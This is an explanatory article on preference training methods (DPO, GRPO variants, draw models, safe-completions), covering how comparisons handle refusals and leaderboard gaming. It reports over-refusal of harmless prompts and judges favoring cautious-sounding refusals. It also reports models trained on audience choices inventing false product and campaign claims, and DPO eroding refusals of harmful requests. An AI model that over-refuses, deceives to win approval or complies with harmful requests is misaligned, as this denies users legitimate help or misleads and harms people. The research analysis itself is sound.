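Much of the computing time is therefore wasted on prompts that are very easy or very hard for the model. DAPO, a method that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, discards groups in which all the responses succeed or all fail and samples more prompts until the batch is full. This makes training more efficient, but it drops prompts that the model always answers dangerously as well as those it always answers well, and only the latter can safely be ignored.

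Near-draws cause the opposite problem. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 become +1.73 for the first response and −0.58 for the other three, although the difference of 0.01 may be only noise in the judge's scores. Dr. GRPO, another 2025 variant, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the update stays proportional to the gap.

Developers can also compare each reward with a figure from outside the group, such as a forecast of how well the model usually does. With a forecast of 0.5, four failures would each get −0.5 and four successes would each get +0.5. The scores now distinguish a group of failures from a group of successes. However, when a model trains on its own responses, subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the average update, because the effects cancel out over all the responses the model could give. An outside forecast can make learning steadier,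 but the model must still produce a safe painkiller dose before training can favor it.

### What DPO leaves undetermined

DPO doesn't sample new responses, so it has a different difficulty. Because its loss depends only on the two responses' relative probabilities, multiplying both by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged.

Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses 2% of the time. (Real responses are long and have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.) These two outcomes of training have exactly the same loss:

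| | Preferred response | Other response | All remaining responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 96% |
| First outcome | 4% | 1% | 95% |
| Second outcome | 0.04% | 0.01% | 99.95% |

In both outcomes, the preferred response is four times as likely as the other. The first outcome is clearly better for the two correct spreadsheet answers, because the model gives good answers more often. The second could be better for the two dangerous painkiller doses, if the probability moves to safe answers. DPO's loss is the same for both outcomes on each prompt.

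Researchers have often found that the probabilities of both responses fall. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the underlying problem likelihood underdetermination. A trained model already gives sensible responses much more probability than meaningless text, so forgetting during further training tends to lower the probability of sensible responses. Once the gap between the two responses is wide enough, DPO's updates shrink almost to nothing and don't bring either probability back up. The lost probability goes to responses that nobody compared, which may be worse than both.

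Their repair starts by splitting DPO's loss into two parts. The first gives each response y a score

s(y) = (average chance that y beats another response) − ½

and raises or lowers the response's probability according to that score. The second part penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model. Over all possible pairs of responses, this penalty reaches zero only when the two models are identical, so it limits how far each probability can move. But DPO calculates it only for the pairs that raters labeled, where it limits nothing except the gap.

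Calculating the penalty for every possible response would take far too long, so Guo, Li and Chen treat all the unlabeled responses as one large response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labeled ones. If training multiplies this probability by C, then in the ideal solution it multiplies the probability of each response with a positive score by more than C, each with a negative score by less than C, and each that draws by exactly C. Training can no longer lower the probability of both responses in a pair without limit.

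For the painkiller prompt, this repair may be worse than the original fault. DPO at least allows both doses to become rare. The new method ensures that the lower dose, which won its comparison, becomes more probable relative to the unlabeled responses as a group, which would include a safe answer that no rater saw. Guo, Li and Chen also accept labels on single responses, but the single-prompt form of their theory subtracts the average label. The method therefore still scores responses relative to one another, even though it determines how probable each should be. If both doses are labeled "undesirable", both score 0 and the model treats them like any unlabeled response.

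Other researchers have changed the loss in simpler ways or selected the data differently. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these fixes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with GPT-4.1 as judge. Before this training, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 10.2%.

| Method | What it does | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Widens the gap in each pair | 16.8% |
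| DPO with a likelihood term | Also rewards making the preferred response more likely | 8.5% |
| DPOP | Penalizes letting the preferred response fall below its starting probability | 4.0% |
| Cal-DPO | Moves each response's score toward a fixed target | 7.5% |
| CHES, keeping 90% of pairs | Removes the pairs most likely to make both probabilities fall | 13.9% |
| MixDPO | Uses DPO on clear pairs, then trains the model to imitate the winner of close ones | 36.7% |

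All three changes to the loss did worse than ordinary DPO, which suggests that a fall in both probabilities doesn't always hurt win rates. MixDPO, the method Pang and colleagues propose, did much better here, but its lead over DPO shrank to five points (14.4% against 9.4%) after a correction for length. It also did worse than DPO on the Arena-Hard benchmark. The results were sensitive to which pairs counted as close. When the model imitated the winners of about half the pairs instead of a tenth, its win rate fell to 2.6%.

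MixDPO and DPOP both assume that the model should be likely to produce the preferred response. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that this assumption can backfire when the model already writes better responses than the preferred ones in its data. It would do even more harm in a pair whose preferred response is dangerous.

### Training on draws

Developers could train on a tied pair as a tie instead of picking a winner. UltraFeedback contains many pairs whose two responses have the same score. In one, both responses correctly say that Ninette de Valois worked in ballet, and both score 8.5, but the standard version of the dataset labels one as preferred. DPO would keep making that response more likely and the other less likely, even though neither is better.

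Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, avoid this with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for draws, based on a proposal that the statisticians Rao and Kupper made in 1967. A response wins only if it leads by a margin α, which gives

P(y wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r′ − α))

where r and r′ are the scores of the two responses. Whatever probability remains after both responses' chances of winning is the chance of a draw. With α at 0.5, the value they use, two responses with equal scores each win 38% of the time and draw 24% of the time. If one leads by a point, it wins 62% of the time, loses 18% and draws 20%.

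When a pair is labeled as a draw, training moves the two scores closer together. If the scores are already equal, it changes neither. This fits the finding that easy questions produce draws, since models with very different ratings can still answer the same question equally well.

Guo, Yin and colleagues trained two models on sets of 20,000 pairs with different shares of draws. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, the results were:

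| Share of draws | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, TODO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO did better than DPO in seven of the eight comparisons. But the draws explain little of this, because TODO was already ahead without them, and Mistral got steadily worse as the share of draws rose. The margin α seems to help even on ordinary pairs. Draws labeled by people gave a better result. On votes from Chatbot Arena, adding 17% draws raised a TODO-trained Mistral's accuracy on clear preferences from 76.8% to 78.5%, while accuracy with DPO fell from 77.5% to 76.3%.

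The formula contains only the difference between the two scores, so two excellent spreadsheet answers and two equally dangerous doses produce the same chance of a draw and the same update. If the scores are equal, there is no update. This is harmless for the spreadsheet answers, but it leaves the model as likely as before to give the dangerous doses. Two refusals that raters like equally would also count as an ordinary draw.

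RewardBench 2, a 2025 successor to RewardBench, tests how reward models handle several equally good answers. Its "Ties" section includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and many wrong ones. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one. The gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one should also be wider than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. If red scores 5.0, green 4.2 and brown 3.9, the order is right, but the model fails the second requirement because the gap between red and green (0.8) is wider than the gap between green and brown (0.3).

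This test is harder than picking the better of two responses because it also penalizes a reward model for scoring equally correct answers differently. But subtracting the same number from every score would not change the result. The test checks whether the scores of correct answers form a group above those of wrong ones. Because it needs both kinds of answer, it would not show whether a reward model could identify prompts for which every response is wrong.

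### Learning from two wrong answers

Pairs of bad responses can still be useful. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, asked whether a model could improve without seeing a correct answer. They collected answers to four kinds of task, removed every correct one, and had language models judge which of two wrong answers was less wrong. If the shortest path through a network has length 5, for example, a path of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. The best judging method agreed with measures of wrongness like this one 70.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

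They then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 4,000 of these pairs. The table shows the share of new questions the model answered correctly when trained with the labels that raised accuracy most on average. For the last column, they trained it on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Task | Before training | Wrong answers only | Correct over wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in facts | 55.5% | 56.5% | 78.7% |
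| Commonsense questions | 66.9% | 67.7% | 71.1% |
| Shortest path | 14.2% | 30.3% | 26.8% |
| Writing biographies | 2.7% | 12.9% | Not reported |

On the shortest-path task, the model more than doubled its accuracy without seeing any correct paths, and it did slightly better than when it trained on correct ones. It barely improved on the two multiple-choice tasks. This makes sense if a model learns from comparisons which direction to improve in. A model trained to prefer a path of length 8 to one of length 11 learns to look for shorter paths, and if it keeps doing so it can reach the shortest. Learning that one wrong fact is closer to the truth than another helps much less in finding the right one.

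The painkiller pair also has a direction, toward lower doses. A model that learned this preference might eventually recommend a safe dose, even though both doses in its training data were dangerous. But unlike a search for the shortest path, a search for lower doses has no natural end point, and the pair doesn't show where the safe range begins or where a dose becomes too low to work.

These results warrant caution because the test sets had only about 60 questions each, and fewer for the commonsense task. More accurate labels also didn't lead to larger gains in accuracy (the correlation was 0.002), so part of the improvement may have come from something other than learning which answer was less wrong. Yao and colleagues chose tasks with indisputable answers and present their method as a supplement to training on correct ones. On average, pairs that included a correct answer raised accuracy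 by as much as 13.4 points, while the best set of wrong-only pairs raised it by 7.0.

Pang and colleagues tested more directly whether the overall quality of a pair matters. They selected 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback in which both responses had high scores and 2,000 in which both had low scores. The two responses in each pair had identical scores, so that only the level differed between the sets. They trained two models on each set with DPO and measured their win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

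| Model | High-quality pairs | Low-quality pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The low-quality pairs gave the better result for one model and the worse result for the other. Pang and colleagues conclude that quality matters slightly, but much less than the gap between the two responses. In a separate experiment with 5,000 pairs in each set, pairs with wide gaps produced clearly higher win rates than pairs with narrow ones.

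This is evidence that DPO gains little from the quality of a pair, but it is weaker evidence about whether quality matters. The differences of 1.2 and 0.5 points are about the size of the standard errors that Pang and colleagues report for similar models. Since the responses in each pair had the same score, the labels gave DPO no reliable difference to learn from, and Llama finished below the 10.2% it had scored before training. DPO's loss also ignores anything the two responses share, so it can't directly use the quality they have in common. Finally, a model that learned to give harmful advice from the low-quality pairs could still have a high win rate if the judge preferred its other answers.

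## Refusal as an option the comparison leaves out

When both responses to a prompt are harmful, the best response may be to decline. But a refusal has no fixed place in a ranking. In the earlier examples, the same refusal would be far worse than either spreadsheet explanation and far better than either painkiller dose. To judge a refusal, a rater has to consider what else the model could have said and what the consequences would have been.

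Comparisons can give misleading results about refusals in three ways. Sometimes neither response is a refusal, so the rater can't choose one. Sometimes a rater rejects a refusal in favor of a response that is more satisfying but harms someone. Sometimes both responses are refusals, and training treats one as a mistake.

### Responses that no one sampled

A model that rarely refuses will rarely produce a refusal to compare in self-play. Refusals are also rare among the responses that the public votes on. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, classified nearly 100,000 Chatbot Arena responses and found that only 2.7% were refusals on ethical grounds.

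The comparison can also leave out a good answer. In one public log of conversations that Kireyev (2026) analyzed in *RAW*, Llama 2 13B refused 68% of the prompts that a moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky. If a developer samples two responses to each of these prompts, both will be refusals at least 46% of the time. Comparing two refusals can't show that a harmless question deserved an answer.

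This is the easiest of the three problems to fix. A developer can write a refusal for every risky prompt, or take responses from other models, and add them to the candidates. Raters can then choose a refusal, though they might still prefer another response.

### Votes come from the person who wanted the answer

Suppose 100 people ask a model how burglars get past a common type of lock. Ninety-five have a good reason to ask, such as securing their own homes, and five are planning a burglary. The model could explain the method in full, give general advice about the lock's weak points, or refuse.

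| Response | Worth to each of the 95 | Effect on others of each of the 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 4 | −100 | −120 |
| General advice | 3 | −10 | 235 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total leaves out whatever the burglars gain. All 100 users would rank the full explanation first and the refusal last, so the Nash policy always gives the full explanation, the only response that does more harm than good. The people whose homes are burgled have no say in the ranking, and they would still have none if users were asked how much they would pay for the better answer. Because the users agree, the problem isn't caused by cycles or by a majority overruling a minority that cares more.

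The best response also depends on who is asking. If only one in 1,000 people sending the same prompt were planning a burglary, the full explanation would have the highest total (3,896, against 2,987 for general advice).

Unlike users, paid raters didn't send the prompt and can follow instructions to consider other people. The problem is most serious when developers learn from their own users' votes or from a public leaderboard.

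### How users and model judges vote on refusals

The painkiller example rests on the assumption that nearly every rater would prefer a refusal to a dangerous dose. Pasch's results give reason to doubt this. He used 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which a user sent one prompt and then voted. After labeling 3,500 responses by hand, he trained a classifier to label the rest, with 88% accuracy. The labels distinguish ethical refusals, which cite harm, legality or propriety, from technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as having no access to current gold prices.

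In a follow-up, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), two language models judged the same pairs. The table shows how often each kind of response won and lost. The remaining comparisons were draws.

| Response | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | Won 36%, lost 33% | Won 46%, lost 44% | Won 50%, lost 47% |
| Technical refusal | Won 16%, lost 46% | Won 27%, lost 59% | Won 24%, lost 66% |
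| Ethical refusal | Won 8%, lost 51% | Won 31%, lost 50% | Won 27%, lost 58% |

Users chose ethical refusals 4% of the time and technical refusals 13% of the time when the other response was an ordinary answer.

Users probably had good reason to vote against many of these refusals. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that received an ethical refusal, including requests for lighthearted jokes and for ways to cheat in video games. Users were somewhat more tolerant of ethical refusals to flagged prompts, but those refusals still won only 11% of their comparisons and lost 43%. On prompts about illegal activity, ethical refusals won 15%, lost 34% and tied the rest. The results don't show whether users who declared a tie found both responses acceptable or neither.

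Longer ethical refusals also won more often, by 9 percentage points per standard deviation of length. They may contain more explanation or alternatives, but Pasch didn't measure these directly.

The model judges were more favorable to ethical refusals than users were. Part of the difference in win rates is because the judges declared fewer draws, which raised the win rate of ordinary answers too. But draws don't explain why users preferred technical refusals to ethical ones while the judges preferred the reverse. After adjusting for length, similarity to the prompt and the type of competing response, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. A technical refusal lowered it by 20, 29 and 20 points, respectively.

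Pasch suggests that the judges learned to favor ethical refusals from their own safety training, and he takes no position on whether they or the users are right. A judge that gives weight to harm could partly represent the interests of people who have no vote. But the follow-up doesn't separate justified refusals from needless ones, so the judges may simply favor responses that sound cautious. Training a model on their verdicts could make it refuse harmless requests more often than its users want.

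### What a refusal costs in ordinary use

A voter on Chatbot Arena sees a refusal next to another response, but most people who use a chatbot see only the refusal and then decide whether to continue. Kireyev measured how much less likely users are to send another message after a refusal. He compared conversations in which a model refused a prompt with ones in which the same model answered an almost identical prompt. Both can occur because models choose their words partly at random.

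Kireyev applied this method to public logs from 15 models. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and log with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect. A simple comparison would have exaggerated the effect, because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue whatever the model says. Users of Koala 13B, for example, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the difference shrank to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, once Kireyev accounted for the prompts.

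The loss from refusing also varied with the users. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points per refusal in a sample of general traffic and 2.9 in a sample chosen for risky prompts. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the written follow-ups to a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further, so more conversation does not always mean the model has helped. Kireyev warns against optimizing for engagement alone and says operators should weigh the loss from a refusal against the harm the refusal prevents.

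Refused users can also turn to another company's model. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from LMArena to estimate how people choose between models that may refuse, and whether they send risky prompts at all. Proprietary models gave better responses than open-source ones and had larger market shares, but they refused more often. This allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same refusal policy, the market could become more concentrated around proprietary models.

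Their results suggest that the value of a refusal depends on other models' responses as well as on the same model's alternatives to refusing. If a rival will explain how to defeat the lock, a company that refuses loses the user and may prevent little harm. Each company then has a reason to refuse less, even if all of them would prefer that no one answered.

### Satisfaction is a poor test of a refusal

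Votes and logs don't record why someone asked a question. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled this by giving each of 480 people a reason to imagine having. One participant might imagine wanting classic jokes for a coffee-table book, and another might imagine wanting the same jokes to adapt into something offensive. Each person rated eight responses, ranging from a flat refusal to a full answer.

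The imagined motive had almost no effect on the ratings. Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with harmful intentions. Among the alternatives, they most liked what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, which gives general information without details that someone could act on. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

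However, the nine language models in the study rarely gave this kind of response. Six automated judges, five of them widely used reward models, often ranked it below every other form of refusal. A developer who relied on such judges would train models away from the form of refusal that people disliked least.

The study has two limitations. The researchers had checked that even the full answers contained nothing harmful, so participants never had to approve of a dangerous one. The study also defines partial compliance as a deliberately vague answer that doesn't mention that anything is missing. Some participants may have liked these answers because they didn't notice that the model had declined, which would be a poor reason to adopt partial compliance.

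In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the person asking might have harmed someone else. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested a case where the user was at risk. They showed 599 people 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some answers were correct and others were plausible but false. The system refused none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group.

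Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. They rated the false answers 0.82 points less accurate than the correct ones on a five-point scale, but still found them more satisfying than no answer. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. A short explanation, such as that the system had found conflicting information, raised this to 1.91 when refusals were rare. When the system refused four questions, the explanation made no clear difference. Refusing also didn't increase trust in the system, since participants didn't rate its other answers as more accurate.

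The participants hadn't chosen the questions and didn't have to act on the answers, so someone about to take a painkiller might care more about accuracy than they did. But each person rated one response at a time on a fixed scale, so the low scores for refusals can't be due to the comparison format. If raters are asked how satisfied they are, false answers will still score higher than refusals even when ratings replace comparisons. Raters need to be asked something else, such as whether the answer is true or whether it could hurt someone.

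### Training one refusal to beat another

When both responses are refusals, training can go wrong even if the labels are reasonable, because DPO can make both responses less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement" and investigates where the lost probability goes.

The first experiments used one-word answers. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely. In a model with one billion parameters, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

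A language model represents each word by a list of numbers, called a vector, and favors words whose vectors line up with its internal state. Training on a pair pushes that state along the difference between the two words' vectors. To see the effect, suppose that one number is enough to represent a word, and that it measures how strongly the word denies something: 3 for "Never", 2 for "No" and −2 for "Yes". Preferring "No" to "Never" pushes the state by 2 − 3 = −1, toward weaker denial. Each word's score changes by its own number times −1:

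| Word | Strength of denial | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | −3 |
| No | 2 | −2 |
| Yes | −2 | +2 |

"No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as the label requires, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both. Training also directly raises the score of the preferred word, "No", so "No" becomes less likely overall only if the effect shown here outweighs that increase.

Longer responses behave similarly. If two refusals are much alike, training against the worse one also discourages refusing, which they have in common. On a harmful request, the main alternative to refusing is to comply.

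Razin and colleagues tested this with two models that already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt. A refusal always beat a response that complied, and a reward model picked the winner when both responses refused or both complied. For more than 70% of the prompts, both were refusals. DPO nevertheless lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. The rate fell by similar amounts on prompts the models hadn't trained on.

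This failure comes from how DPO learns from stored pairs, and the constant-sum game doesn't require it. Suppose a model gives each of two refusals 45% of the time and complies 10% of the time. Raters prefer the first refusal to the second 60% of the time, and prefer either refusal to compliance 95% of the time. Against the model's own output, the first refusal wins 59% of comparisons, the second 50% and compliance 9.5%. The idealized self-play update favors responses with higher win rates, so compliance becomes rarer. Fresh samples would also help in practice, because once a model began to comply, new pairs would contain a refusal and a harmful answer, and raters would prefer the refusal.

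Razin and colleagues found two fixes that work with stored pairs. One adds a loss term that rewards making the preferred response more likely. The other keeps only the 5% of pairs whose responses are least alike, as measured by the model's internal representations. Both prevented the drop in refusals, and the filter raised the refusal rate more. Later researchers have proposed losses that limit how far the probabilities of both responses can fall.

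The models that Razin and colleagues tested are small and date from 2024, and developers no longer have to rely on stored pairs to teach refusals. Newer models do still refuse. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partially 4%.

### Rewarding safe help

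OpenAI's safe-completion training, which it used for GPT-5, avoids comparing refusals with each other. It scores each response separately for helpfulness h and safety s, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

reward = h × s

A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. Suppose a response that gives a dangerous painkiller dose scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that explains the danger and sends the user to a pharmacist might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Even the bare refusal gets a higher reward than the response that gives the dose. The rule is less strict about minor violations. A response that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would get a reward of 0.7, more than either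 refusal.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* explains why OpenAI stopped relying on a simple choice between answering and refusing. Its earlier model o3 refused a request for instructions on setting off fireworks material from a distance, but gave the same information when the request read like an engineering problem. o3 judged the user's apparent intention, which is easy to disguise. OpenAI now asks whether the response itself would make harm materially easier. The model can answer in full, give only general information, or refuse and suggest something else. It still refuses if the user states a clear intention to cause harm.

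To test the method, OpenAI trained two otherwise matched models, one with safe completions and one with conventional refusals. Three to five reviewers judged the models' responses to each of 2,000 prompts related to illegal activity. They rated the safety of each response separately, then said which was more helpful. They considered 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. That model also gave a third fewer responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe.

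In automated grading, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the grading rules, which give a bare refusal the lowest mark. Automated grading also flagged slightly more unsafe responses to malicious prompts about illegal activity, though these were probably less severe.

Other developers seem to have moved in the same direction. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), a growing body of research trains models to explain their refusals and offer safer alternatives, and the paper's own method aims to add both without weakening the refusal. Li and colleagues found that current models softened refusals mainly by offering or providing an alternative. But most models still gave moral reasons for refusing, often describing the request as wrong, and refusals of this kind did worst in the Arena votes. Li and colleagues worry that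 such language could shame or provoke people who ask about sensitive subjects.

### Letting refusals compete

Someone who favors comparisons can reply that a refusal is also a response, so raters can compare it with the others. The developer would add a refusal and a cautious partial answer to the candidates for every risky prompt. This would be enough for the painkiller prompt, as long as raters recognize the danger and care more about it than about getting an answer.

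It wouldn't be enough for the question about the lock. All 100 users would still prefer the full explanation, and the Nash policy would still give it. The developer also has to choose different judges or ask them a different question. OpenAI did both. Its reviewers hadn't sent the prompts, and they had to say which response better balanced helping and avoiding harm. They were much more likely to choose the safe-completion model. If reviewers judged the lock question the same way, general advice could beat both the full explanation and the refusal. The game would then select it without any scores, because the choice of response to a single prompt depends only on how the responses rank.

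To get that order right, however, reviewers need to know who sends the prompt. With the values in the table, the full explanation is best if fewer than about 1.1% of the people asking are planning a burglary, general advice is best between about 1.1% and 23%, and a refusal is best above that. A reviewer who sees only the prompt and the responses would have to guess that share, but a company might estimate it from its records and write a policy for reviewers to follow.

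## What optimizing for wins has done to models

A rater who lacks the right information can reward a bad response whether scoring it alone or comparing it with another. When a model trained to win starts to flatter or mislead people, the cause may therefore be the constant-sum payoff or the rater. One way to tell which is to consider how the same rater would score each response alone. A rater who prefers a flattering answer to a plainer one because they enjoy flattery would also give it a high score, so dropping comparisons would change little. But if a rater gives two answers with dangerous painkiller doses 1 out of 10 each, the rater has judged both correctly, and only the comparison makes one of them a winner.

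Companies compete too, for customers and for places on leaderboards. That contest would continue however raters recorded their opinions.

### Publishing the best of many scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million contests on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model on the site and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

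The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, even if every model is equally good. Singh and colleagues entered the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average, equivalent to winning 53% of its contests against an exact copy of itself.

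Arena replied, correctly, that the two scores agree within their margins of error, but that is why publishing only the higher one is misleading. Arena also put the advantage at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had simulated gains of up to 100 points, but Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of scores themselves. As Arena pointed out, private testing also helps developers find their best model if the versions really differ. Arena promised to mark some heavily tested models' scores as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

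The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that only a few favored companies knew they could test many versions. Arena says that its policy has been public since March 2024 and applies to everyone. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Arena runs the ranking and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in it.

If users gave each response one to five stars instead of voting between pairs, a company could still test 27 versions and publish the highest average.

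Companies also receive the questions that users send to their models, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of this data. To measure how much the data helps, they trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of Arena data in the training mix. On ArenaHard, the copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112% over the copy with none. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% with no Arena data to 65.9% with 70%.

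Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted to one test without improving in general. Arena answers that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions with a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. A more favorable explanation is that practice on questions people really ask may improve answers to them in ways a multiple-choice test would not detect. Under either explanation, practice on a test's questions should raise the score whether the judge compares answers or grades them individually.

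### A special version of Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" that differed from the one people could download. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the model's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's responses in them were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

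Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Much of the fault here was poor disclosure, because Meta used votes on one model's responses to promote a model that responded differently. It is harder to say whether pairwise voting encouraged the style. Tripathi and colleagues found that an assertive or elaborate manner influenced comparisons more than it influenced scores given to each response separately, but their judges were language models. The released contests don't show whether people would have liked Maverick's long answers and emoticons as much without a plainer answer beside them.

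### Winning customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether models become less honest when they learn from an audience's choices. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each message started from a factual source, and the models had instructions to stay truthful. For each source, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. One method trained the model to imitate the message most of the audience preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

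After training with text feedback, the models won 50.5% to 57.5% of contests against their untrained selves. GPT-4o then checked the messages against their sources for five kinds of harm:

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
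| False claims in a campaign | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encourages unsafe behavior | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| False claims in a news post | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The clearest increase was in Qwen's news posts, where the number with false claims rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. In one example, the death toll of a bombing changed from at least 78 to 80. The exception was Llama's news posts, which became more accurate.

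Several of the other changes are small. In their summary, El and Zou report a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, from about 23 misleading pitches to 27. They pair this with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from the other training method. For elections, they pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. The results also changed when El and Zou described the simulated people only by facts such as age and income. Populism and misleading pitches still increased, but false campaign claims didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

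The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, compared with 55.9% for the simulated audience. These results don't show that people preferred it because of false claims.

The simulated audience saw only the two messages, so it couldn't check them against the source. One product description didn't mention what a watch case was made of, but the trained model called it soft, flexible silicone. A shopper rating pitches one at a time might well have scored that pitch above one that mentioned no material. This suggests the audience's lack of information mattered more than the comparison format.

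However, El and Zou did not train a model on separate scores. They also had no control model trained on randomly chosen messages, and such a model might have drifted from the facts too. Qwen's sales pitches give some reason to suspect it would have. When Qwen learned only by imitating winners, its rate of misleading pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but it won just 50.1% of contests, so the additional misleading pitches brought almost no advantage.

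Competition between sellers could still make things worse. If two equally matched shops both train their models this way, each keeps about half the customers, and the customers read more false claims. The shops' efforts cancel out, much like mutual sabotage between workers in Lazear's tournaments. A shop that earned money only from satisfied customers would have less reason to make up a claim like the one about the silicone case.

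### Corrections that lose the comparison

A judge can also miss an improvement that the user asked for. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a language model plant errors in answers to 500 difficult requests. In one example, the model removed the condition from a database command that should delete only inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account.

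A model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with a short note from a simulated user explaining the fix and once without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the note to judge whether each revision had fixed the error. It also compared the two revisions without seeing the note. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

| Model and source of the problem | Fixed with feedback | Fixed without | Judge preferred revision with feedback | Judge preferred revision without |
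|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 95.6% | 86.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 80.8% | 49.2% | 51.2% | 34.3% |
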